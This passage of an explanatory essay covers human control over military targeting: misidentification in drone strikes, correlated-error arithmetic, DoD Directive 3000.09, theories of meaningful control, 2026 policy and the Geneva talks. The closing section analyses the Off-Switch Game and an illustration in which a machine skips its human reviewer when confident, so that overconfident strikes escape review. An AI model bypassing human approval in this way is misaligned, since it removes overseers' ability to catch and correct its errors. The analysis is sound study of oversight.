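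The first row contains a mistake in logic as well as in judgment. If seeing a rifle makes it more likely that a man is a fighter, failing to see one when it might have been visible must make it at least slightly less likely. A crew that counts both results as evidence against him is no longer testing whether he is a fighter.

The last row covers the assessment after the strike, which is supposed to catch errors. The team took the fireball as confirmation, and senior officials defended the strike for more than two weeks. Meanwhile, reporters on the ground traced Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews. Few strikes in remote parts of Yemen or Somalia get that much scrutiny, so armed forces probably undercount such mistakes.

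Confirmation bias is easier to see after a mistaken strike. Bombers also carry bags and load containers, and a team that dismissed all such signs would miss real attacks. Just Security makes the fairer criticism that the military had no routine for challenging its interpretation, such as a red team.

### Why ten observations can add little to one

Errors are correlated when a shared cause makes them tend to occur together. If someone has picked the wrong car, six drones watching it provide six views of the wrong car. The report about supplies in Kabul came from a different source, but it counted against Ahmadi only if the ISIS-K leader was in his car, which was itself in doubt.

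A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a car is carrying a bomb. If it is, everything the driver does will look suspicious. If it isn't, there are two possibilities. There is a 20 percent chance that the crew made a mistake at the outset, such as linking a tip to the wrong house, which makes all of an innocent driver's errands look suspicious. Otherwise each errand has only a 10 percent chance of looking suspicious by accident. After n suspicious errands and no innocent ones, Bayes' rule gives

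P(bomb) = 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ).

With one errand, an innocent driver looks suspicious 28 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). A crew that forgets about the shared mistake will treat every later errand as a fresh test with the same 28 percent error rate, and will become far too confident:

| Suspicious errands | Probability of a bomb if errors were independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
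| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 93% | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9997% | 83% |

The first errand raises the probability from 50 to 78 percent, and the next nine together raise it only to 83 percent, where it would remain even after a hundred errands. They rule out a run of coincidences, but they can't rule out that the driver came from the wrong house, because an innocent driver from that house would have produced the same ten observations.

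A check that doesn't depend on the original tip can change the estimated probability of a bomb much more. Suppose the crew contact someone who knows the people at the office where the car stopped. This contact vouches for an innocent driver 80 percent of the time and for a bomber 10 percent of the time. If the contact vouches for the driver, the probability of a bomb falls from 83 to 38 percent. If not, it rises to 96 percent.

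The figures are invented, and real video is less one-sided than the example. An innocent driver may do something that even a suspicious crew can't explain away, such as collecting children from school. Longer surveillance then helps, as long as the crew accept the evidence. In Uruzgan, the analysts reported children within minutes, but the crew argued with them.

### Alarms that other evidence corrected

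The helicopter crews over Uruzgan recognized the mistake only after they had fired, when they saw the clothing for themselves. Two false warnings of nuclear attack, by contrast, did not lead to strikes.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet missile launch. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and learned that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Data from an exercise had entered the live system. The check worked because the fault was in the computers, which the officers had bypassed.

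In the better-known case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

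Soviet ground radars can't see over the horizon. David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for The Washington Post in 1999, pointed out that they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. When Petrov made his decision, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The lack of a radar sighting was therefore almost worthless as evidence at that point, although in a common version of the story it is how he knew the alarm was false. It became strong evidence later, once real missiles would have been in view.

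Petrov compared the alerts with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start, and he thought that a country starting one would launch far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system and did not treat its five alerts as five separate confirmations. Specialists checking the satellites' pictures told him that they could see no missiles. He was still far from certain, and later put the odds of a real attack at about even.

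His judgment was good, but others can't safely copy his reasoning, because it would have led an officer to the wrong conclusion during a real attack with a few missiles.

### What reduced civilian casualties in Afghanistan

Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, looked for patterns across many incidents in Afghanistan and found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible. In these cases the soldiers hit the people they meant to hit, but had mistaken civilians for combatants.

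In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers whose outpost had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. One appeared to have a weapon slung across the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. They were girls who carried sickles to cut grass for their animals and were using their headscarves to hold it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

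From 2009, McChrystal changed how the NATO-led force planned its operations. Planners had to give more thought to the risk to civilians and to alternatives to heavy weapons, such as placing snipers in advance. They also used more pattern-of-life checks to learn what was normal in an area. A week of such checks on the ridge in Kunar might have shown girls cutting grass there.

The force then caused fewer civilian casualties. The analysts found no apparent reduction in mission success and no increase in casualties among the force's own troops, and in some settings missions became more effective. They think the changes worked because soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

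This wartime comparison is encouraging, but it was not an experiment. Several measures changed at once, and so did the fighting, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from pattern-of-life checks. Mission success is also hard to measure, and the counts depend on the military finding out whom it has killed. Both the Uruzgan strike and the Kunar attack came after the reforms had begun.

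Analysts in the same line of research found that, for one period in Afghanistan, drone strikes had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of strikes by crewed aircraft, although drones can watch a place for much longer. They blamed complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and thought that faith in the drones' cameras and precise weapons had led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different kinds of missions, so a drone would not necessarily do ten times worse on the same target.

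### Which further information is worth waiting for

More video of the man in the yard is worth waiting for only if it could change the crew's decision. That is more likely if they decide beforehand what would count against their suspicion. If they agree at the start that a visit to a school or clinic would make them reconsider, they will find it harder to dismiss such a visit three hours later.

Looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the first tip is usually better than watching for longer. A mistaken software flag can mislead later analysis as easily as a mistaken human tip can, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, makes the mistake harder to notice.

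Some of the most useful checks take little time. In February 2010, American snipers in Afghanistan shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. Afghan police beside them recognised him afterwards as a local farmer. In Kabul, Ahmadi's car reached the aid office more than seven hours before the strike, but the team reportedly never learned what the building was. They could have found out by checking a list of aid organisations' addresses, if the list was up to date. Military records of buildings are sometimes out of date, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

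Local knowledge can also mislead. The Afghan troops in Uruzgan told the Americans that only enemy reinforcements would drive down that road at night with their lights on. A red team can be wrong too, like the one that doubted bin Laden was in Abbottabad. These sources are valuable because they may expose mistakes that the camera can't, but they help only if their reports reach the person deciding. The analysts in Florida were right about the children, but their observations reached the soldiers second-hand.

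Protective measures can allow more time for these checks. McKenzie said that the Americans closed the airport gates in response to the threats, which slowed the evacuation but also made an attack harder. In the model of striking now or waiting, closing the gates lowers the expected harm from delay, so the commander can demand better evidence.

When no independent evidence can arrive in time, more watching may be pointless, but that is not in itself a reason to strike. In the car example, the probability of a bomb stays at 83 percent however long the crew watch, so a commander who must be nearly certain has to let the car go or stop it some other way.

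## What counts as human control over a strike

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people chose the targets, approved the attacks and fired the missiles, and both strikes killed only civilians. Advocates of human control know that people make mistakes, but they hope a person will catch some of the errors a machine would miss, and they want someone to be accountable for the rest. Whether an arrangement achieves this depends on what the person can see, how long they have to decide and whether they can refuse, and the official standards are vague on all three.

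### The wording of the main standards

The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Almost every part of this phrase leaves room for interpretation. The rule mainly governs design, so a weapon might comply even if its operator approves every suggestion without reading it. However, the armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. Because the rule mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment may come from an officer who orders the launch long before the weapon finds a target. "The use of force" can cover much more than a single attack.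 "Appropriate" sets no minimum, and the US government said in a 2018 paper for UN talks that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation and that computers may perform some functions better than people.

The same paper defends using the word "judgment" rather than "control", because an operator might control every part of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. This is a good point, but campaigners use almost the same example to explain what they mean by meaningful control.

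Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Richard Moyes listed four requirements for such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; a chance to judge and intervene in time; and accountability. The list doesn't specify how much information is enough or how many seconds a person needs. Horowitz and Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), warned against holding autonomous weapons to a standard that ordinary weapons fail. Gunners, for example, have long fired at places they can't see.

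The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and keeps the flexibility of "appropriate". According to the Turkish news site Anews, the group later agreed, before November 2026, on elements for a possible set of rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

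| Standard | What people exercise | How much | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The use of force |
| Article 36 | Control | "Meaningful" | Individual attacks |
| UN expert group's 2025 draft | Judgement and control | "Context-appropriate" | The use of autonomous weapons |
| British policy of 2022 | Involvement | "Context-appropriate" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |

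"Involvement" is the weakest of the nouns, because people can be involved in an attack without deciding anything. But the choice of noun probably matters less than the specific duties that come with it, since soldiers can follow those duties and inspectors can check them. In its 2023 report, for example, the UN group called on states to limit, where necessary, the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

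The American directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for instructions. The weapon's controls must make clear which actions the machine will take and which the operator has to take. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and two of those officials and one other must approve them again before forces receive them.

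Whether a weapon needs that senior review depends on the definitions in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive copied in AGORA, a public database of AI rules. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected the target, while one told to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous because it selects the target itself. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, and neither do supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

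The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* summarises a section on notifying such waivers that Congress included in its 2026 defence act. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a defence official declined to comment on individual systems when asked whether any weapon had ever gone through the 2012 version of the review.

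The directive's main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The term describes malfunctions well but fits the Kabul strike badly, because the commander intended to hit Ahmadi's car and the missile hit it. Requiring weapons to carry out people's intentions does not prevent strikes on targets that people mistakenly chose.

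### Theories of control

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to define control more precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

One proposed condition for human control is tracking, which requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. If a school bus parks beside a radar that a weapon is about to attack, the commander has a strong reason to stop the attack. The system tracks that reason only if the bus's arrival would stop the attack, either because the weapon detects the bus or because someone watching intervenes.

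The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A commander who has never learned how a weapon recognises its targets doesn't satisfy this condition, though an engineer in the same chain might.

On this theory, a person can fire a weapon without having meaningful control. People made every decision in Kabul, but the arrangement they worked in failed to track an obvious reason to hold fire, the children in the yard. By the same logic, a weapon with no human operator could be under meaningful control if it reliably stopped whenever its users would have wanted it to.

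It is difficult for the theory to specify whose reasons count. If a commander is indifferent to shepherds, a weapon that ignores them tracks his reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by requiring the weapon to track the relevant moral reasons, but someone then has to decide which reasons are relevant. The law of war can settle much of this. Tracking is also hard to prove because nobody can test every change of circumstances, but testers can put a bus, a child or a surrendering soldier into a scene and see whether the attack stops.

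Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini take a more practical approach in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They want a person to catch failures, to be accountable, and to make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. They adapt a scale of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
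2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects the target and attacks, while a supervisor can stop it.
5. Software selects targets and attacks within goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the strictest levels by default and let states agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming projectiles. The right level would depend on the mission, the surroundings and how the weapon works. An inspector could apply the scale more easily than a test of moral reasons. But the scale ranks arrangements by who acts and doesn't measure how much that person knows. It ranks an officer who approves strikes blindly, at level 3, above a level-4 supervisor with clear video and plenty of time. Amoroso and Tamburrini do want operators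 to understand their systems well enough to question them, but the level alone doesn't measure that understanding.

Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the last person to act before the weapon fires. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target, and relies on the analysts who identified it, the lawyers who reviewed it and the planners who chose the weapon. In Ekelhof's view, control is already spread across this whole process, and autonomous weapons would become part of it.

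This account of how air forces operate seems accurate, and it explains why a rule about the operator alone would miss many of the important decisions. But spreading control over many people can weaken it. In Uruzgan, the analysts' report of children got weaker as others passed it on, and each person could assume that someone else had done the checking. A long process gives more chances to catch an error only if the people in it can see the evidence and stop the attack.

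### Three invented cases

The differences between these standards are easier to see in particular arrangements.

- **Hurried approval.** Software proposes strikes on people. The approving officer sees a location and a score, has ten seconds to decide and can't open the evidence behind the score.
- **A limited area and time.** Staff check a stretch of desert, find two enemy radars and no civilians nearby, and launch a weapon that will attack any radar of that type there within the next hour. They can't call it back.
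- **An uninformed supervisor.** A weapon selects vehicles near a front line. A supervisor sees each one on video 30 seconds before the attack and can stop it, but doesn't know why the weapon chose it.

None of the theories was written for exactly these cases, but they would probably lead to the following results:

| | Hurried approval | Limited area and time | Uninformed supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
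| US directive | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Autonomous, so allowed only after senior review or a waiver | Autonomous but supervised; still needs review, because it isn't purely defensive |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails unless the software itself responds to the right reasons | Passes only if nothing is likely to change within the hour | Catches visible problems only; someone else must understand the system |
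| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the checks before the officer | Passes if the planning was good | Depends on the checks before the supervisor |

Hurried approval best meets the formal criteria for human control, because a human is in the loop and, under the American definitions, the officer selects the target. If the recommendations come from separate software and an ordinary aircraft drops the bomb, the directive may not apply to the software at all, because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. Yet the officer sees nothing that could reveal a mistake, so the officer's review has no value. The directive requires controls that let operators make informed decisions, so this arrangement arguably violates it. But without the senior review, fewer people would be in a position to object.

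The supervisor is better placed than the hurried officer because the video shows the target. A supervisor who sees a school bus can stop the attack. But if the error lies elsewhere, for example in an intercepted call that analysts linked to the wrong car, the supervisor sees an ordinary car and has no reason to intervene.

The power to stop an attack reduces the error rate only when the person using it can tell correct targets from wrong ones. Suppose a weapon selects 100 vehicles, ten of them wrongly, and the supervisor can't tell which. Stopping 20 attacks at random would prevent, on average, two wrong attacks and 18 right ones, so one in ten of the remaining attacks would still be a mistake. A supervisor who could examine the evidence might stop eight of the wrong attacks and nine of the right ones. Only two of the remaining 83 attacks, or about 2.4 percent, would then be mistakes.

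In the desert, nobody approves an individual attack, but the staff who launch the weapon may know more about its likely targets than either of the others. Their main problem is that conditions can change after they check the area. If a civilian vehicle stops beside one of the two radars once every 50 hours on average, the chance of this happening during the weapon's one-hour flight is about 2 percent, and over a whole day it would be 38 percent. In a larger area with twenty such radars, the chance would be 18 percent within an hour. Limits on area and time therefore serve much of the purpose that approval serves elsewhere, provided that the first check was sound and the area has as little civilian traffic as the staff believe.

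The weapon in the desert has the least human involvement at the moment of attack, but it still looks safer than the hurried approval. A standard that ranks the hurried approval higher gives too much weight to the final decision to approve. Approval can still be useful, since an officer with the evidence and two minutes to review it might do better than any of these arrangements.

### The argument that a person must approve each attack

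Many campaigners want more than good planning. The argument for requiring approval of every attack runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody may attack a person without first judging, on the facts at the time, that this person is a lawful target and that the attack would not harm others excessively.
2. A machine can't make that judgment in the full sense, because it doesn't understand what killing someone means and can't answer for it.
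3. People can't make that judgment about a particular person before they know whom the weapon has found.
4. Therefore a person must make it after the weapon has found the target and before it attacks.
5. To make it, the person needs evidence, time and the freedom to refuse.
6. Therefore a properly informed person must approve each attack.

The opening claim fits Sari's reading of the duty to verify, which requires more than choosing a category of target. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) supports the claim about answerability. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that with a truly autonomous weapon, none of the programmer, the commander and the machine can fairly be blamed.

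The argument is much stronger for people than for objects. Attacking a radar raises no question of the target's dignity or surrender, and a sensor may be able to detect what makes it a target. The attack can still kill bystanders, but good planning can reduce that risk. Whether a man is a fighter, a farmer with a rifle or a fighter trying to surrender depends on what he is doing and why, which is harder to describe in advance.

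#### Whether people judge better than machines

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. Real soldiers are frightened, tired, angry and biased, so a machine could lack human understanding and still follow the law more reliably than they do.

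The crew over Uruzgan are a fair example of what Heller means. But people's poor judgment doesn't show that a given machine judges better, and a machine that learned from people's decisions may repeat their mistakes. The objection is also about error rates, but part of the argument for approval is about responsibility, and someone who believes a machine would make fewer mistakes can still want a person to answer for each death.

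Heller's side can reply that human approval often brings little accountability. People approved the Kabul strike, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish any of them. A rule that puts a person in charge of each attack makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but investigators and courts still have to do it. The rule may even lead to a hurried officer being blamed for software that other people built and bought.

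#### Whether a weapon only carries out its user's will

On a "will-extending" account, an autonomous weapon extends the will of the person who launches it, as a long-range missile does, and makes no decisions itself. A commander who orders an attack on every enemy radar in an area has already decided to attack each of them, and the weapon only locates them. Michael Robillard makes a similar argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), treating a weapon's apparent decisions as the earlier decisions of the people who made it.

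This argument is persuasive for the weapon in the desert, but less so as the target description gets looser. A commander who sets a weapon to attack armed men in a valley has not decided to kill the shepherd who carries a rifle to protect against wolves, because the commander never thought of him. Human soldiers also receive general orders, but a soldier who meets the shepherd can see that the order doesn't fit and hold fire. A weapon carries out its user's decision only to the extent that the user could foresee what would match the description, so responsibility for an unforeseen death depends on how carefully the user checked what else might match.

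The account answers Sparrow in many cases. If a commander launches a weapon into a town without knowing how it tells fighters from residents, it seems fair to blame the commander for the deaths that follow, just as it would be if the commander had fired blindly.

#### Speed and jamming

Human approval takes time and usually needs a radio link. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. In Ukraine, drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). A force that waits for approval will lose some ships and drones and miss some opportunities, and its own people may die as a result.

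Defense against incoming missiles is a good reason for an exception, but the exception can be narrow, because defenders are shooting at an object and have no time to do anything else. The American directive and Amoroso and Tamburrini's model both allow it.

Jamming is a harder problem because it can cut the drone's link to the person who approves strikes. The drone could then return, crash harmlessly, carry on towards a target a person has already chosen, or look for a new one. A rule requiring human approval allows it to carry on if the target hasn't changed, but not to look for a new one. Losing the link makes approval impossible, but doesn't by itself make an attack permissible, just as a patrol that loses radio contact with its headquarters doesn't gain permission to shoot at people it hasn't identified.

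Requiring human approval still puts a military at a disadvantage, and a greater one if the other side accepts no such limit. That is a strong argument against requiring approval for every target, including tanks in an empty field. It is weaker when the targets are people in a town, because mistakes there are more likely and harm people who gain nothing from the drone's success.

#### What counts as one attack

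Any such rule also depends on how much a single approval may cover. One approval can reasonably cover an artillery barrage on a trench, without the commander approving each shell. But if one approval could cover a swarm of drones searching for targets across a province for a day, the rule would forbid almost nothing. Supporters of requiring approval therefore need limits on area, time and number of targets as much as their opponents do.

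The best version of the rule seems to be that someone with the evidence and enough time should approve each target when an attack is aimed at people or civilians may be near. For military objects in places that staff have checked recently, strict limits on the weapon can replace approval. This rule would allow a tightly limited weapon to attack military objects in a recently checked desert without approval of each target, but it would forbid a strike on people that someone approved in a hurry. Sorting the two cases by whether a human is "in the loop" or "out of the loop" would give nearly the opposite result.

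### American policy in 2026

American policy has moved towards less human involvement, at least in its plans. The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Only the 2018 edition is public, but Bloomberg News reviewed the new one for an article NDTV carried in June. The new doctrine describes present systems as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

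These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they don't by themselves authorise anything. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so that statement can be accurate even if the chapter is right about what may come next.

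The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December, so it is unclear whether the department missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity, as it had with the doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest public version.

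The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure AI systems are reliable and controllable, but it never mentions human judgment over the use of force. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The uninformed supervisor could meet that definition without knowing why the weapon selected any of its targets. Commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but the memorandum has no comparable passage about who approves an attack.

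A week after the memorandum, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to object to a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that cutting tests and reviews could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. An adversary might even deceive a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly into causing such an incident, so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Commanders therefore have a selfish reason to want careful testing, which may persuade some who find the moral arguments too abstract.

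The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define the directive's main phrase. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is stricter than requiring it to design weapons that allow such judgment. People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also collect data on failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

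The records would mainly help investigators find out, after a strike, why the weapon chose its target. They would help the uninformed supervisor only if the system also showed them in time and in a form that someone could understand within 30 seconds.

The Pentagon is setting up a command for such weapons, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating.

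### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Software suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic, an American AI company, provided models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

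The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its terms, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the company's role in defence work.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic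 has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government is reasonably concerned that a supplier could change or withdraw software during a war. The June memorandum tells agencies to prevent this through contracts or other means. Many people would also prefer that elected officials, rather than a company, decide how the armed forces fight. But the maker of a system may know its weaknesses better than the buyer, and refusing to sell it for a task it can't perform safely is ordinary caution.

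Even a successful contract clause would be a weak form of human control. The Pentagon could buy another company's model, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow people to hurriedly approve targets that the software proposed.

### The British review

Britain is considering a similar change. In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that defence officials were thinking about dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be right, but it fails as a legal argument because an enemy's disregard for civilians doesn't release a force from its own duty to verify targets. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" is loose enough that the government might change its practice considerably and still use the same wording.

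### The Geneva talks

Governments had a chance to agree on international rules in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. On 21 November, governments instead gave the expert group two more years to work on an instrument. The group is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

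Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States and Israel likewise opposed the push for binding rules. The existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as governments that resist a treaty often argue, but it leaves open how sure an attacker must be and how anyone can verify a target that a weapon will select later.

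The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. In 2021 it had recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of all others. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two partner organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes campaigners who called the result "watered-down".

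Most governments agree with the campaigners. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters could move the talks to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Willing governments negotiated it outside the convention after talks within the convention had failed to produce a ban. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and several European members have left it since 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would have the same weakness, though it might still influence what other armies buy.

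Even a strong treaty might leave a large gap, because the Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons. A system that requires an officer to approve each strike generally falls outside the talks, even if the officer knows very little and takes only seconds to approve.

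## How much a human reviewer adds to a machine's recommendation

An officer's decision to approve or reject a strike is another source of information, like a second drone that might confirm a target's identity. Officers make errors, accepting some bad recommendations and rejecting some good ones, and their review takes time.

Suppose that software recommends a strike on the man. On an invented scale, striking the right man is worth 10, striking the wrong one −30 and not striking 0. If p is the probability that the software is right, a strike without review is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 75 percent. Now add a reviewer who approves a share a of the correct recommendations and a share b of the wrong ones, and let d be the cost of the delay. The average result becomes

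10pa − 30(1 − p)b − d.

Leaving out the delay, different reviewers give these results:

| | Software right 70% of the time | Software right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strike without review | −2 | 8 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | −2 | 8 |
| Reviewer who stops 80% of wrong strikes and 10% of right ones | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| Perfect reviewer | 7 | 9.5 |

If the machine is right 70 percent of the time, a commander with no reviewer should hold fire and get 0, so a perfect reviewer adds 7. A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, and does harm if the commander would otherwise have held fire but takes the approval as confirmation. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, even a perfect reviewer adds only 1.5, because there are few mistakes left to catch. The imperfect reviewer adds 0.25, but would be worse than no reviewer if they stopped 15 percent of the right strikes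 instead of 10.

### When a machine gains from asking

The same arithmetic applies to a machine that can choose whether to ask a person first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

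Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The machine's gain from asking is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the machine thinks possible. The first term is the expected result of asking, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Δ is again the value of information, here the information in the person's decision. If the machine is already certain of U, that decision adds no information, and any chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason to bypass them. Asking is also useless if the person's answer is unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which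 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

When the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how sharply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules what the machine would have done. Consulting the person adds more value when the machine is less certain and when the person responds more to the real value of the action. The last term is the value that would be lost if these decisions to overrule were random.

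Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss weapons, and their game has no penalty for asking, so applying it to targeting is only an illustration. Suppose a correct strike is worth 10, a mistaken strike −30 and no strike 0, and that waiting for a perfect reviewer subtracts 2. At 70 percent confidence, asking is worth 5 on average and is clearly the best choice. At 95 percent, asking is worth 7.5 and striking at once is worth 8, so a machine built to get the best average result would strike without asking. With these figures, it would do so whenever its confidence was above about 93 percent.

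The machine's 95 percent estimate may be wrong. If the machine is right only 70 percent of the time, it still strikes without asking, and the average result is −2 instead of the 8 it calculated, whereas asking would have given 5. Thirty strikes in a hundred, rather than the expected five, hit the wrong person. The reviewer sees none of them, so the machine's overconfidence removes the check that could have exposed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, though one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

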